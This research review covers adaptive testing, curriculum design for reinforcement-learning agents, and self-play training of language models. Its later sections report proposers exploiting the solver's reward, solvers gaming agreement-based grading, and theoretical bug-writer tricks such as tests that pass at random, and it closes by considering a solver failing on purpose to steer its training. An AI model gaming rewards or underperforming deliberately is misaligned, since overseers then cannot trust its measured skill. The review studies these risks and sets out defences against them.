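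### Limiting how often a question appears

A larger question bank doesn't help much if the program keeps choosing the same questions. Some questions separate strong examinees from weak ones more sharply than others, a property called discrimination. A question with twice the discrimination gives four times the information at the ability level it measures best. A program that always picks the most informative question will therefore use the most discriminating ones again and again.

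Han simulated 2,000 examinees who each received 20 questions from a bank of 400. If the program had used all the questions equally, each would have appeared in 5% of the tests. When it always chose the most informative question, it used at most half of the bank.

The Sympson–Hetter method caps how often each question appears. The test maker first simulates many tests to find out how often the program would select each question. It then gives each question a probability of actually appearing once selected:

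$$P(\text{appears}) = P(\text{selected}) \times P(\text{appears} \mid \text{selected}).$$

Suppose the cap is 20% and the program would select question A in 50% of tests. Whenever the program selects A, it gives the examinee A with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and otherwise goes on to the next-best question.

When the program passes over a question, it selects others more often. Suppose B is always next in line after A. If the program passes over A in 30% of tests, it selects B in those tests as well as in the ones where it would have selected B anyway.

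| Question | Selected before the cap | Passed on from the question above | Selected in total | Probability of appearing once selected | Share of tests in which it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – | 50% | 0.4 | 20% |
| B | 10% | 30% | 40% | 0.5 | 20% |
| C | 5% | 20% | 25% | 0.8 | 20% |

B was well below the cap at first but now needs a limit too. Real question banks have many such chains, so the test maker has to repeat the simulation and adjust the probabilities until no question exceeds the cap. Changing even one question in the bank means doing this again.

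The method caps each question's exposure across all examinees together. If a fifth of examinees are very able, a hard question could appear in only 20% of tests and still reach every very able examinee, and they could then share it with each other. A stricter version sets a separate cap for each ability level.

### What randomizing costs

Choosing at random among several good questions loses little precision if they are all close to the examinee's level. Under the Rasch model, a question half a logit away from that level still gives 94% as much information as a perfect match. In Han's simulations, picking at random from the best few questions didn't severely reduce precision, but it only slightly reduced how often the most-used questions appeared.

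The Sympson–Hetter method kept every question below the 20% cap. Stricter control generally makes a test less precise, because the program more often has to use a worse question. Precision fell most with separate caps for each ability level. Errors rose sharply for examinees more than 1.5 standard deviations above or below average, because the bank had too few very hard and very easy questions to spread among them.

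Test makers can also avoid overuse by saving the sharpest questions for later in the test. Early on, the estimate of ability is so rough that a sharp question may be aimed at the wrong level. In Han's simulations, this approach spread use fairly evenly without any random choice, but it needs a large, well-balanced question bank and doesn't work if test length varies.

None of these methods can stop people from sharing questions, so test makers also look for signs that a question has leaked. In 2018, Choe, Zhang and Chang proposed watching for questions that examinees suddenly answer more accurately and more quickly. In their simulations, checking both response times and accuracy caught more leaked questions, with fewer false alarms, than checking accuracy alone.

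### Giving unusual answers less weight

A test without review must still handle honest slips. Suppose an examinee with an ability of 2 misreads the first question, with a difficulty of 0, and the other 29 questions are well matched to that ability. Under maximum likelihood, the slip lowers the final estimate by about 0.14 logits.

Robust estimators reduce the effect of such answers. *A Robust Parameter Estimation Method for Addressing Aberrant Responses* proposes a method that gives more weight to answers on questions well matched to the examinee's ability. If a program weighted each answer by how much information its question gives, the slip in the example would count 0.42 times as much as an answer to a well-matched question and would lower the ability estimate by about 0.06 logits. The published method uses its own weighting formula. In simulations, it improved accuracy both for examinees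 with unusual answers and for those who answered normally.

For tests where examinees can change their answers, *Adaptive Weight Estimation of Latent Ability* (Wang, Xiao and Cohen, 2021) gives different weights to successive answers to the same question. Weighting is limited in both kinds of test because a wrong answer to an easy question may reflect either a slip or a real gap in knowledge, and the answer alone isn't enough to tell which.

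## Adversarial curricula that distort what an agent believes

An adaptive test measures ability without trying to change it. In training, the choice of items also shapes what the learner expects of the world. Those expectations can be wrong even if the learner never tries to exploit the teacher.

### Choosing levels by regret

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Researchers often train it on many versions of a simulated world, known as levels, such as mazes with different walls. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced unsupervised environment design, in which a teacher program generates the levels and adapts them to the agent.

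A teacher that simply looked for levels where the agent fails could end up producing mazes that nobody can solve. Many of these teachers therefore look for high regret, which is the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define it for a level $\theta$ and a policy $\pi$, the agent's rule for choosing actions, as

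$$\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi',\theta) - V(\pi,\theta),$$

where $V$ is the expected total reward. If the best route through a maze earns 10 points and the agent earns 4, the regret is 6. If a wall seals off the goal, nobody can earn anything, so the regret is 0 and the teacher has no reason to choose that maze.

The teacher usually can't compute the best possible score, so it needs an estimate. The 2020 method, PAIRED, trains a second agent and looks for levels where the second outperforms the first. As the first agent masters simple levels, the teacher has to generate more complex ones. Prioritized Level Replay instead tries random levels, stores those with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) builds on this method.

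### A goal the agent can't see

Suppose an agent walks down a corridor to a junction and has to turn left or right. The goal is on the left 80% of the time, and nothing the agent can see shows which side the goal is on. The best policy is to always turn left, which succeeds 80% of the time.

An agent with this policy fails on every level with the goal on the right, so the teacher repeats those levels. If it shows each of them six times as often as a level with the goal on the left, the share of training episodes with the goal on the left falls to

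$$\frac{0.8 \times 1}{0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 6} = 0.4.$$

A right turn now succeeds in 60% of training episodes, so the agent learns to turn right. Outside training, the agent succeeds 20% of the time instead of 80%.

Jiang and colleagues call this kind of distortion curriculum-induced covariate shift. The agent in the example has no model of the teacher and has absorbed the frequencies in its training data, like the trainee who left a radiology course expecting tumours in half of all patients. An agent that represented the selection policy could correct the distortion. If it knew that the teacher showed right-hand levels six times as often, it could count each of those episodes as one sixth of an episode. The shares of 0.4 and 0.6 would become 0.4 and 0.1, restoring the left-hand share to 80%.

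The skew may not stay at 40%, because once the agent turns right, it fails on left-hand levels and the teacher starts to repeat those instead. Even if the agent and teacher reached a balance, the agent would still do badly. An agent that turns left with probability $p$ has a regret of $1-p$ on left-hand levels and $p$ on right-hand ones. The larger of these is smallest at $p = 1/2$, so an agent that minimizes its worst regret guesses at random and succeeds half the time.

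*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) describes another problem. Practice cannot bring the worst regret at this junction below 0.5, so a teacher that selects only for the highest regret may keep choosing the junction and never show the agent a maze where practice would eliminate a regret of 0.3.

Some newer teachers, including the one in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), look for levels that the agent solves only some of the time, which doesn't require knowing the best possible score. But an agent that guesses at the junction also succeeds only some of the time, so the success rate alone can't distinguish a half-learned skill from luck.

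### When a skewed curriculum helps

Jiang and colleagues show that the shift changes the best policy only if the agent is still uncertain about the feature when it has to act. If a sign at the junction pointed to the goal, the agent could learn to follow the sign under any mix of levels that included goals on both sides.

When the agent can see the feature, a skewed mix can even be useful. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in mazes where a mouse looks for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. An agent that trains on random mazes may learn to run to the corner and ignore the cheese, because it rarely loses reward by doing so. This is called goal misgeneralization, where the agent remains capable but pursues the wrong goal. A teacher that looks for high-regret mazes will find the ones with the cheese elsewhere and repeat them until the agent follows the cheese.

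The researchers prove that an agent can't misgeneralize in this way if its worst-case regret is close to the lowest possible, although a near-maximal average reward doesn't rule it out. In their experiments, regret-based training reduced the problem but didn't always eliminate it. Their main proof assumes that the agent can observe the level, but the agent at the junction can't.

### How SAMPLR corrects the bias

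Jiang and colleagues propose a correction called Sample-Matched PLR (SAMPLR). The teacher can still choose a skewed set of levels, but the agent learns from outcomes that follow the true frequencies.

They tested it in a racing game where any tile of the track may have black ice. The agent can't see the ice, and the car can neither brake nor accelerate on it. Most real tracks have little ice. The probability of ice on each tile varies from track to track according to a Beta(1, 15) distribution, which has a mean of 1/16, or about 6%.

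Training works as follows:

1. The program decides at random whether to try a new track or replay a stored one. On a new track, it only estimates the agent's regret. It trains the agent on the replayed tracks.
2. During a replay, the program counts the icy tiles $N_+$ and clear tiles $N_-$ that the car has visited. It applies Bayes' rule with the true distribution as the prior, which gives a posterior of Beta($1+N_+$, $15+N_-$).
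3. It copies the car's exact physical state into a second simulator and redraws the ice on all unvisited tiles from this posterior.
4. The second simulator carries out the agent's next action and returns a reward and a new state.
5. The agent learns from this result, known as a fictitious transition, instead of from the ice on the teacher's track. The program also uses it to update the track's estimated regret.

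Suppose the teacher chooses a track with ice on 40% of its tiles, and four of the first ten tiles are icy. The posterior average is (1 + 4)/(16 + 10), or 19%. The agent gets to practise driving after meeting a lot of ice, but it learns to expect ice on 19% of the tiles ahead, which is correct for a real track that starts this way.

At the junction, the agent has seen nothing that reveals which side the goal is on. The program would therefore redraw the side each time, so turning left would succeed 80% of the time no matter which levels the teacher repeated.

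SAMPLR adapts off-belief learning, a technique that stops cooperating game-playing agents from developing private codes by having each agent learn as if its partner's past moves came from a fixed, known policy. In SAMPLR, the agent learns as if the teacher had drawn the hidden feature at its true rate, so it infers nothing from the teacher's choice.

### What the correction assumes and guarantees

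SAMPLR requires a simulator that the program can set to any state. The designer must also know the true distribution of the hidden feature, or estimate it from samples. Jiang and colleagues warn that such an estimate can be biased, for example about the demographics of a system's users, and the agent would inherit that bias. The teacher must also give every possible setting some chance of appearing.

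Let $\overline{U}_\theta(\pi)$ be the reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect, under the true frequencies, from the situations that arise on level $\theta$. Suppose training brings the agent within $\epsilon$ of the best policy on the levels where its regret is highest. Then for every level $\theta$ and every other policy $\pi'$,

$$\overline{U}_\theta(\pi) \ge \overline{U}_\theta(\pi') - \epsilon.$$

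The guarantee holds because the agent's shortfall on any level is at most its shortfall on the worst levels, which training has reduced to $\epsilon$ or less. Training on randomly drawn levels would limit only the average shortfall, so the agent could still fail badly on rare levels. In practice, the guarantee depends on how well the teacher can find the worst levels using estimates of regret.

### Drawing the hidden feature at its true rate

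A simpler correction lets the teacher control everything except the hidden feature, which the program draws from its true distribution. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. In the junction example, the teacher could still choose the corridor's length, but the program would draw the goal's side at random. This removes the bias and needs no second simulator.

Naive grounding is enough when the hidden feature affects only the final reward. In one experiment, an agent had to kick open locked doors to get through up to eight rooms, then eat an apple or a banana. The apple was the right choice 70% of the time but was worth only 3 points, while the banana was worth 10 when it was right. Always choosing the banana earned 3.0 points on average, and always choosing the apple earned 2.1.

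The apple becomes the better choice if it is right more than 10/13 (about 77%) of the time, so a small skew can change the best policy. The uncorrected curriculum alternated between the two fruits, and its agents did worst. Agents trained on random levels struggled and levelled off at about 1.0 point. Agents trained with naive grounding, which is identical to SAMPLR in this task, learned to choose the banana and could solve levels with more rooms.

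Naive grounding limits the curriculum when the hidden feature affects what happens during an episode. Under the Beta(1, 15) distribution, the probability that a track's ice rate exceeds 40% is $0.6^{15}$, about 1 in 2,100. An agent trained with naive grounding would hardly ever practise on such a track, whereas SAMPLR's teacher can store one and repeat it.

Jiang and colleagues compared the methods on Formula 1 tracks, which were longer and more complex than the training tracks. The table shows average scores over ten training runs.

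| Chance of ice on each tile | Random levels | Uncorrected curriculum | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

With the true amount of ice, the two corrections did equally well, and both clearly beat the uncorrected curriculum. SAMPLR's advantage was statistically significant at 40%, 60% and 80% ice, although no method produced good driving in the two iciest settings. A SAMPLR training run took 42 hours, compared with 24 for the other methods, so it is worth using mainly when rare conditions matter. The experiment gave SAMPLR a perfect second simulator and the exact distribution of ice, and it might gain less if it had to learn either from data.

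In the experiment, the uncorrected curriculum showed the agent too little ice, probably because clear tracks allow higher scores and regret grows with the scores available. This is the opposite of the example Jiang and colleagues use to introduce the problem, in which a self-driving car meets too much ice in training and becomes too cautious. A designer who tried to correct the mix by hand could easily have made it worse.

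### Questions written to fool a model

Supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, has a related problem. To make training data more challenging, researchers sometimes pay people to write questions that a current model gets wrong. They hope that a model trained on these questions will rely less on superficial patterns.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions about the same Wikipedia passages, either with or without a language model to fool. Those given a model, either BERT or ELECTRA, earned a bonus for every question that fooled it. The researchers then trained models on equally large sets of each kind of question.

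Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests but worse on a collection of 12 other datasets. BERT trained on ordinary questions did significantly better on nine of the 12 than BERT trained on adversarial ones, by more than 10 percentage points on six.

Training on questions selected more strongly for fooling the model did more harm. On SQuAD, a widely used test, BERT matched the correct answer exactly on 56% of questions after training on ordinary ones. This fell to 52% after training on a random sample of questions from workers who were trying to fool it, and to 43% after training only on questions that had fooled it. The gap remained when the training set also included 23,100 of the original training examples. BERT then scored 48% on SQuAD with the successful adversarial questions and 57% with ordinary ones.

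The workers seem to have avoided types of question that the model handled well. Of 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 started with "when", compared with 50 of the 1,130 that had fooled BERT. The type of a question is visible to the model, unlike the side of the goal at the junction, so the main harm here was probably a lack of practice with some types. Other workers checked only about a fifth of all the questions, so some may also have fooled the model because the worker who wrote them had marked the wrong answer.

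Adversarial data can do better over many rounds. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) studied a different task, deciding whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. Crowdworkers wrote sentences about ten paragraphs over 20 rounds. For one group, the researchers retrained the model after every round, so the workers had to keep finding new weaknesses.

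Ordinary data produced the best model for the first four rounds. By the end, the model trained on the evolving adversarial data made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. It reached 84.4% accuracy on a test written by experts, compared with 93.2% for people. But that test used the same ten paragraphs as the training data, and on two datasets with other texts, all the models did about equally well. Each adversarial example also cost about twice as much as an ordinary one.

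### Giving chosen examples less weight

Someone who knows how likely each item was to end up in the data can correct for the selection afterwards, as in the junction example. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) derives the weights for this correction in active learning, where a program chooses which items in a large pool a person should label.

Suppose the program labels $M$ of $N$ items, and its $m$-th pick was $r$ times as likely as it would have been under a uniform draw from the items still left. That item gets the weight

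$$w = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right)\frac{N-M}{N-m}.$$

For example, the program might plan to label 100 of 1,000 items. If its first pick was six times as likely to be chosen as under a uniform draw, that item gets a weight of 0.25. If the pick was half as likely, the weight is 1.90. The weights approach 1 as the program labels more of the pool, because a fully labeled pool needs no correction.

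With these weights, the average loss on the labelled items is an unbiased estimate of the average loss over the population. This works only if every item still in the pool has some chance of selection, since no weight can make up for items the program never picks. A program that would otherwise always take the highest-scoring item can meet this condition by occasionally choosing at random.

The correction improved linear regression but made neural networks slightly worse. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to two errors that partly cancel out. A program that selects hard items makes the model's loss look too high, while a flexible network memorizes its training items, which makes the loss look too low. Removing only the first error means it no longer offsets the second. They therefore recommend the weights mainly for testing models, where memorization isn't a problem.

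### Larger models

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) followed this advice with larger models in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*. They used the weights to estimate how well models such as Llama 2, with up to 70 billion parameters, classify texts. A second, often smaller, model chose which texts to label. For the same number of labels, the median error of the estimate was 32% lower than with random selection.

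The method failed in one case because the program kept choosing mislabeled texts. The researchers found that 75% of the 45 texts on which the model had done worst were mislabeled. Removing such texts solved the problem. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) has since extended unbiased testing to tasks where the model generates its answer and to models that handle more than text.

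Some researchers skew training data on purpose. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) describes a method that can give a language model more attempts at problems it rarely solves, and treats the resulting weights as part of the training objective. For instance, if the objective is the average logarithm of the success rate $p$, each problem's weight is $1/p$, so a problem the model solves 10% of the time counts nine times as much as one it solves 90% of the time.

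*Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) examines how shifts in the curriculum interact with learning in game-playing agents, and whether methods that stabilize training help these agents keep adapting.

Researchers do not appear to have tested SAMPLR on large language models. Resetting the simulator would often be easy, because a program can copy a half-finished text and continue it in many ways. Knowing the true distribution would be much harder. For example, the hidden feature might be what a user means by a vague request, and nobody has reliable figures for how often users intend each meaning. In self-play, where one model writes problems for another to solve, there may be no true distribution to match.

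## Language models trained on problems chosen by their own success rate

Developers of language models often favour training problems that the model solves only some of the time, because under a widely used training method, the model learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves.

The method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is a form of reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at one problem, and a program scores each attempt, usually with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) explain in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, GRPO then compares each score with the rest of the group:

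$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, $A_i$ is 1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one.

If all eight are right, every score equals the mean, so training has nothing to reinforce. The same is true if all eight are wrong. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ produces such a group of $n$ attempts with probability $p^n + (1-p)^n$:

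| Success rate | Wasted groups, 8 attempts | Wasted groups, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | Almost none |
| 70% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 43% | 19% |
| 95% | 66% | 44% |

The figures are the same for success rates equally far below 50%. Problems with success rates anywhere between 30% and 70% are useful, since at most 6% of groups of eight are wasted. Larger groups are wasted less often, but every extra attempt takes computing time.

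### One adaptive sampler, step by step

As a model improves, more of the problems in a fixed set become ones it always solves, so random sampling wastes more attempts. In *UI-Mate* (2026), Tencent's Hy Frontier Team describes a sampler that shifts practice towards an agent's weak areas. The agent is a model that operates a computer by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard.

Each training round uses a fixed number of tasks, and the agent attempts each one several times. The sampler splits this number into a base share and an adaptive share. The base share has the same mix of application domains as the whole task collection, regardless of how well the agent does in each. The adaptive share goes to domains where the agent does poorly.

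To find them, the sampler looks at recent attempts. If domain $d$ has $V_d$ valid attempts and $S_d$ successes, its success rate is $\hat p_d = S_d/V_d$. The domain is weak if

$$\bar p - \hat p_d \ge \delta,$$

where $\bar p$ is the success rate over all the domains considered and $\delta$ is a fixed threshold. The sampler considers only domains with enough valid attempts and few technical errors, so it doesn't mistake a crashed computer for a lack of skill.

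Suppose the agent recently succeeded in 70 of 100 email tasks, 60 of 100 spreadsheet tasks and 20 of 100 image-editing tasks, for an overall rate of 50%. With a threshold of 15 percentage points below that rate, only image editing counts as weak, so it gets the adaptive share, up to the per-domain limit.

A low success rate in a weak domain may just mean that some of its tasks are impossible, so when tasks have similar priority, the sampler first picks those whose recent groups contained both successes and failures. No task appears twice in a round. Spare places go back to the base share if fewer than two domains have reliable figures, if no domain is weak, or if the weak domains run out of tasks.

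The team found that models trained with adaptive sampling and a method for crediting individual steps learned faster, often matching ordinary training in fewer than half as many updates. But they did not consistently reach a higher final success rate, which the team attributes mainly to limits in the coverage and quality of the data.

### Training a model to write the problems

In proposer–solver training, a model writes new problems, whereas a sampler can only choose from existing ones. An early system, *Absolute Zero* (2025), had one model propose and solve coding tasks, and *LongZero* (2026) cites later versions for games and agents. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to mathematics without using any problems or answers from humans.

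The proposer and solver in R-Zero start as copies of the same model. The proposer writes a problem, and the solver, which stays fixed during this phase, answers it ten times. There is no answer key, so the program treats the most common answer as correct. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that match it, the proposer's reward is

$$r = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac12\right| - \frac{|C|}{B}\right).$$

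The last term penalizes repetition. $B$ is the number of problems in the batch, and $|C|$ is the number with wording similar to this one. Before the penalty, a problem's reward is 1 if five of ten answers agree, 0.6 if seven agree, and 0 if all ten agree. If a quarter of the batch is worded like the problem with seven matching answers, its reward drops to 0.35.

The proposer then stays fixed and writes 8,000 problems. The program keeps those on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers agree. The solver trains on these problems using GRPO, with a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the majority. The cycle then repeats with the improved solver.

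Training this way raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on seven mathematics tests from 43% to 50%. Problems from an untrained proposer raised it only to 45%, so training the proposer helped. In a separate comparison, removing the repetition penalty lowered the mathematics score by 3.3 points, and removing the filter lowered it by 1.7 points and the general reasoning score by 4.5.

This reward's weakness is that $\hat p$ measures agreement instead of correctness. If only half the answers agree, the problem may be either hard or ambiguous. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) similarly objects that, for agents learning to use tools, the solver's uncertainty doesn't show whether a problem calls for a tool.

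Huang and colleagues also found that performance eventually fell at every model size they tried. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round, while the 4-billion-parameter model improved for three.

### Proposers that settle on a few templates

One likely reason for the decline is that the proposer keeps writing the same few kinds of problem. Dineen and colleagues ran R-Zero for five rounds and found that most of this narrowing happened between the first and second. The average difficulty score, based on the solver's accuracy, rose from 0.50 to 0.86 with 4B models and from 0.71 to 0.92 with 8B models. The filter rejects problems that score above 0.7 as too easy, and by the last round only 6.4% of the 8B proposer's problems passed.

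The repetition penalty didn't prevent this because it compares wording. Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, points out that the penalty misses repeated problems that are worded differently and keeps no record of earlier rounds. In Dineen and colleagues' experiment, standard measures of repeated wording stayed flat while the variety of the problems collapsed.

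The answers were also unreliable. In the last 8B round, 510 problems passed the filter. Another language model judged 465 of them to be well posed, but only 163 to have a correct answer. After all five rounds, the solver averaged 39.4% on six mathematics tests, hardly better than the 38.9% it scored before any training.

Dineen and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the proposer exploiting the solver's success signal by finding templates that reliably cause errors or disagreement, without learning what makes a problem hard. The proposer doesn't need a model of the solver to do this, because training reinforces whatever wording earned a reward. By the end, most of its problems were too easy to earn much, so it seems to have kept repeating wording that had worked earlier rather than following a successful strategy. The solver trained on whatever problems it received, and nothing in the experiment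 suggests that it inferred how the proposer chose them.

### What a perfect proposer would do

A more capable proposer might do worse damage. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained one model both to insert bugs into real software and to repair them. The bug writer gets −1 if its bug fails a set of validity checks. Otherwise, the reward depends on the share $s$ of repair attempts that succeed:

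$$r = \begin{cases} -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1,\\ 1 - 1.8\,s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The repairer earns more from easy bugs, and the bug writer earns more from hard ones, as long as somebody solves them. With eight attempts at a bug that the repairer fixes with probability $p$, the bug writer's expected reward is

$$1 - 1.8\,p - 1.8\,(1-p)^8.$$

This is highest when $p$ is about 0.26. At $p = 0.05$, the expected reward is −0.28, because all eight attempts will probably fail.

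The bug writer can therefore do well by holding the success rate near one in four, whether or not the repairer learns anything. Wei and colleagues describe two ways it could do this. If the bug writer controls the tests, it can write one that passes at random with the desired probability. Requiring the test to give the same result each time doesn't fully prevent this, because the test could compute a seemingly random result from the text of the submitted code. That result would vary between attempts but not between reruns on the same attempt.

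The other way is to keep making one narrow kind of problem harder. If the solver often fails at long multiplication, the proposer can keep adding digits. It can also chain problems together and require every answer to be right. For example, a solver that gets each problem right 80% of the time will complete a chain of six about 26% of the time. If it improves to 90%, the proposer can restore nearly the same rate with a chain of 13. The solver then practices only this kind of problem.

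Both strategies come from a theoretical analysis, and Wei and colleagues did not observe them in training. They add that even a superintelligent proposer might not find such strategies if it weren't aware of its own situation. They did observe that when the instructions simply asked for bugs, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Telling it to remove substantial pieces of code or undo past changes gave better results.

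Rewarding the bug writer according to the repair rate helped little more than rewarding it just for passing the validity checks. The researchers suspect that a single noisy number carries too little information about what makes a bug hard. If so, the bug writer had barely learned to control the solver's success rate, let alone exploit it. The system as a whole still raised scores on two software-repair benchmarks by 10.4 and 7.8 points.

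### Collapse without a filter

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much protection a filter gives, using a 4B model that wrote short Python programs and predicted their output. Before training, the model predicted 14% of outputs correctly. The filter, which the paper calls a gate, ran each proposed program twice and admitted it only if it worked and gave the same output both times.

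Accuracy rose to between 67% and 71% with the gate and fell below 1% without it. This happened whether the solver was rewarded for matching the program's real output or for agreeing with its other attempts.

The two kinds of reward failed in different ways. A solver rewarded for agreement can get the maximum reward by giving the same answer every time, even if it is wrong. Within about 200 steps, the solver's answers agreed almost perfectly and almost none were correct. When all the attempts in a group get the same score, GRPO has no differences to learn from. The solver exploits the grading policy here, but it gains nothing by influencing which problems come next.

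When the solver's answers were graded against the programs' real output, the proposer wrote programs whose output could vary between runs or depended on how the computer displays decimals. The reward then no longer measured whether the solver understood the program.

Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate matters more than the reward, but their second experiment qualifies this. They repeated the test in a tiny programming language where every valid program outputs one whole number. Without a gate, solvers rewarded for agreement fell from 53% to 38% or 18%, while those rewarded for the real output stayed close to where they started. Rewarding the real output was therefore enough to prevent collapse when the problems couldn't be ambiguous, but the model needed the gate to improve.

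Checking the proposer's work against the truth does not compensate for grading the solver on agreement. In the Python task, this combination collapsed even faster than when neither role had access to the real output. Pu and colleagues think clean, well-structured programs helped the solver's answers converge.

The researchers also let some of the rejected programs through. This table shows what happened when both roles trained without access to the real output:

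| Share of rejected programs admitted | Accuracy on the trained task |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.4% |
| 5% | 66.8% |
| 20% | 65.1% |
| 40% | 0.4% |

The first warning sign, a growing gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy during training, appeared well before accuracy dropped. At 5%, the gap had already grown from 0.16 to 0.44. The collapse did not show in the average score on a broader set of tests, which at 40% was still slightly above its starting level.

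Letting through a small share of rejected programs may be less safe than the table suggests. When the researchers trained with a strict gate for 150 steps and then admitted 5% of rejected programs, accuracy at step 500 was 48%, compared with 69% under the strict gate.

However, the gate can't ensure that the proposer keeps coming up with new problems. Late in training, fewer than 1% of its proposals were usable, and progress stopped once the solver had exhausted the stored problems.

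### Forcing the proposer to vary its problems

Dineen and colleagues propose a remedy called vocabulary dropout, which makes it harder for the proposer to reuse a template. The program blocks a random 15% or 25% of the proposer's vocabulary, apart from a few symbols needed for formatting. The blocked words change with every batch, so the proposer can't keep using a fixed set of replacements.

With 8B models, blocking 25% of the vocabulary raised the solver's average after five rounds from 39.4% to 43.8%. It also increased the number of problems that passed the filter and had a correct answer from 163 to 325. To check that the problems themselves were better, the researchers removed those with unconfirmed answers and used the rest to train a new 4B model, which scored 41.3% when trained on the problems from vocabulary dropout and 38.2% when trained on the ordinary ones.

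The method is sensitive to model size. With 4B models, blocking 15% raised the average by one point, but blocking 25% lowered it by almost two. When an 8B proposer wrote problems for a 4B solver, vocabulary dropout lowered the score by 1.4 points, so more variety doesn't improve the teaching of a proposer that is already badly matched to its solver.

Mishra's method, Prism, rewards the proposer for covering neglected topics. It sorts problems into 128 groups by meaning and tracks how often the proposer has recently written problems from each group. If $n_c$ is the count for a problem's group and $\bar n$ is the average count, the program multiplies the reward for suitable difficulty by

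$$1 + 5e^{-n_c/\bar n}.$$

A problem from an untouched group receives about twice the reward of an equally suitable one from a group with an average count. A problem that is too easy or too hard still receives no reward. Prism favours problems on which about 75% of the solver's answers agree, rather than 50%.

Prism scored 3.98 points higher than R-Zero on AMC, a set of competition problems, and 3.68 higher on Minerva Math. It also starts each new proposer from the latest solver, so the topic bonus may not account for the whole gain. The 128 groups come from an existing collection of about 12,500 problems, so the method needs some outside data.

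### A little human data

Outside data can also help more directly. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave the proposer up to five human examples each time it wrote a problem. The solver trained on a mix of human and generated problems of middling difficulty. The human examples were 1% (about 2,300) or 5% (about 11,600) of a collection of 232,000 problems. The table shows average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

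| Training | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, no human data | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| With 1% of the human data | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| With 5% of the human data | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, with all the human data | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The 8B model trained on a twentieth of the data matched a model trained on all of it, but the 4B model did clearly better with all the data. Some of the improvement over R-Zero may come from training the solver on human answers rather than from better proposals.

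The extra material can be documents instead of solved problems. In a system called SPICE, the proposer writes questions about real documents. SPICE scored 51.4 with the 4B model and 55.4 with the 8B model, according to figures Yu and colleagues took from its developers. Wei and colleagues also recommend basing problems on a wide variety of real code or documents. They advise against letting the proposer move far from its original instructions, because a proposer that trains long enough might discover the strategies that teach nothing.

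### Reserving part of the practice

The base share in *UI-Mate* keeps some practice independent of the agent's results. Similarly, Gu and colleagues' system first draws candidate problems from a fixed distribution, and the curator chooses only among those. Their basic algorithm also gives every problem a minimum chance of selection, which makes it possible to detect when a neglected problem has become useful.

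Their method outperformed random sampling and other adaptive methods. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, its score was 28.6% higher in relative terms than the best alternative's. But this result measures the whole system, and neither it nor the faster training in *UI-Mate* shows how much the reserved share contributes or how large it should be. The case for the reserved share rests mainly on reasoning. It limits how far the curriculum can drift, which reduces the risk that the model learns a distorted picture of the problems it will face later.

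### Could a solver fail on purpose?

A solver that understood how its results affect its training could in principle fail on purpose to steer that training, as some examinees do to get easier questions. The effect would depend on the selection policy. The sampler in *UI-Mate* would give the solver more tasks from a domain where it failed, much like a tutor that uses mastery learning. A sampler that drops problems with no successes would instead stop giving the solver the problems it always failed.

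None of the experiments above tested whether a solver can work this out. Researchers who studied the question in 2026 regard deliberate failure as a possible problem in training sufficiently capable models. There appears to be no known case of a model failing deliberately and spontaneously during ordinary training. This is only limited reassurance, because a success rate alone doesn't show whether a model is failing on purpose or lacks the skill.

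## Evidence that language models model their graders

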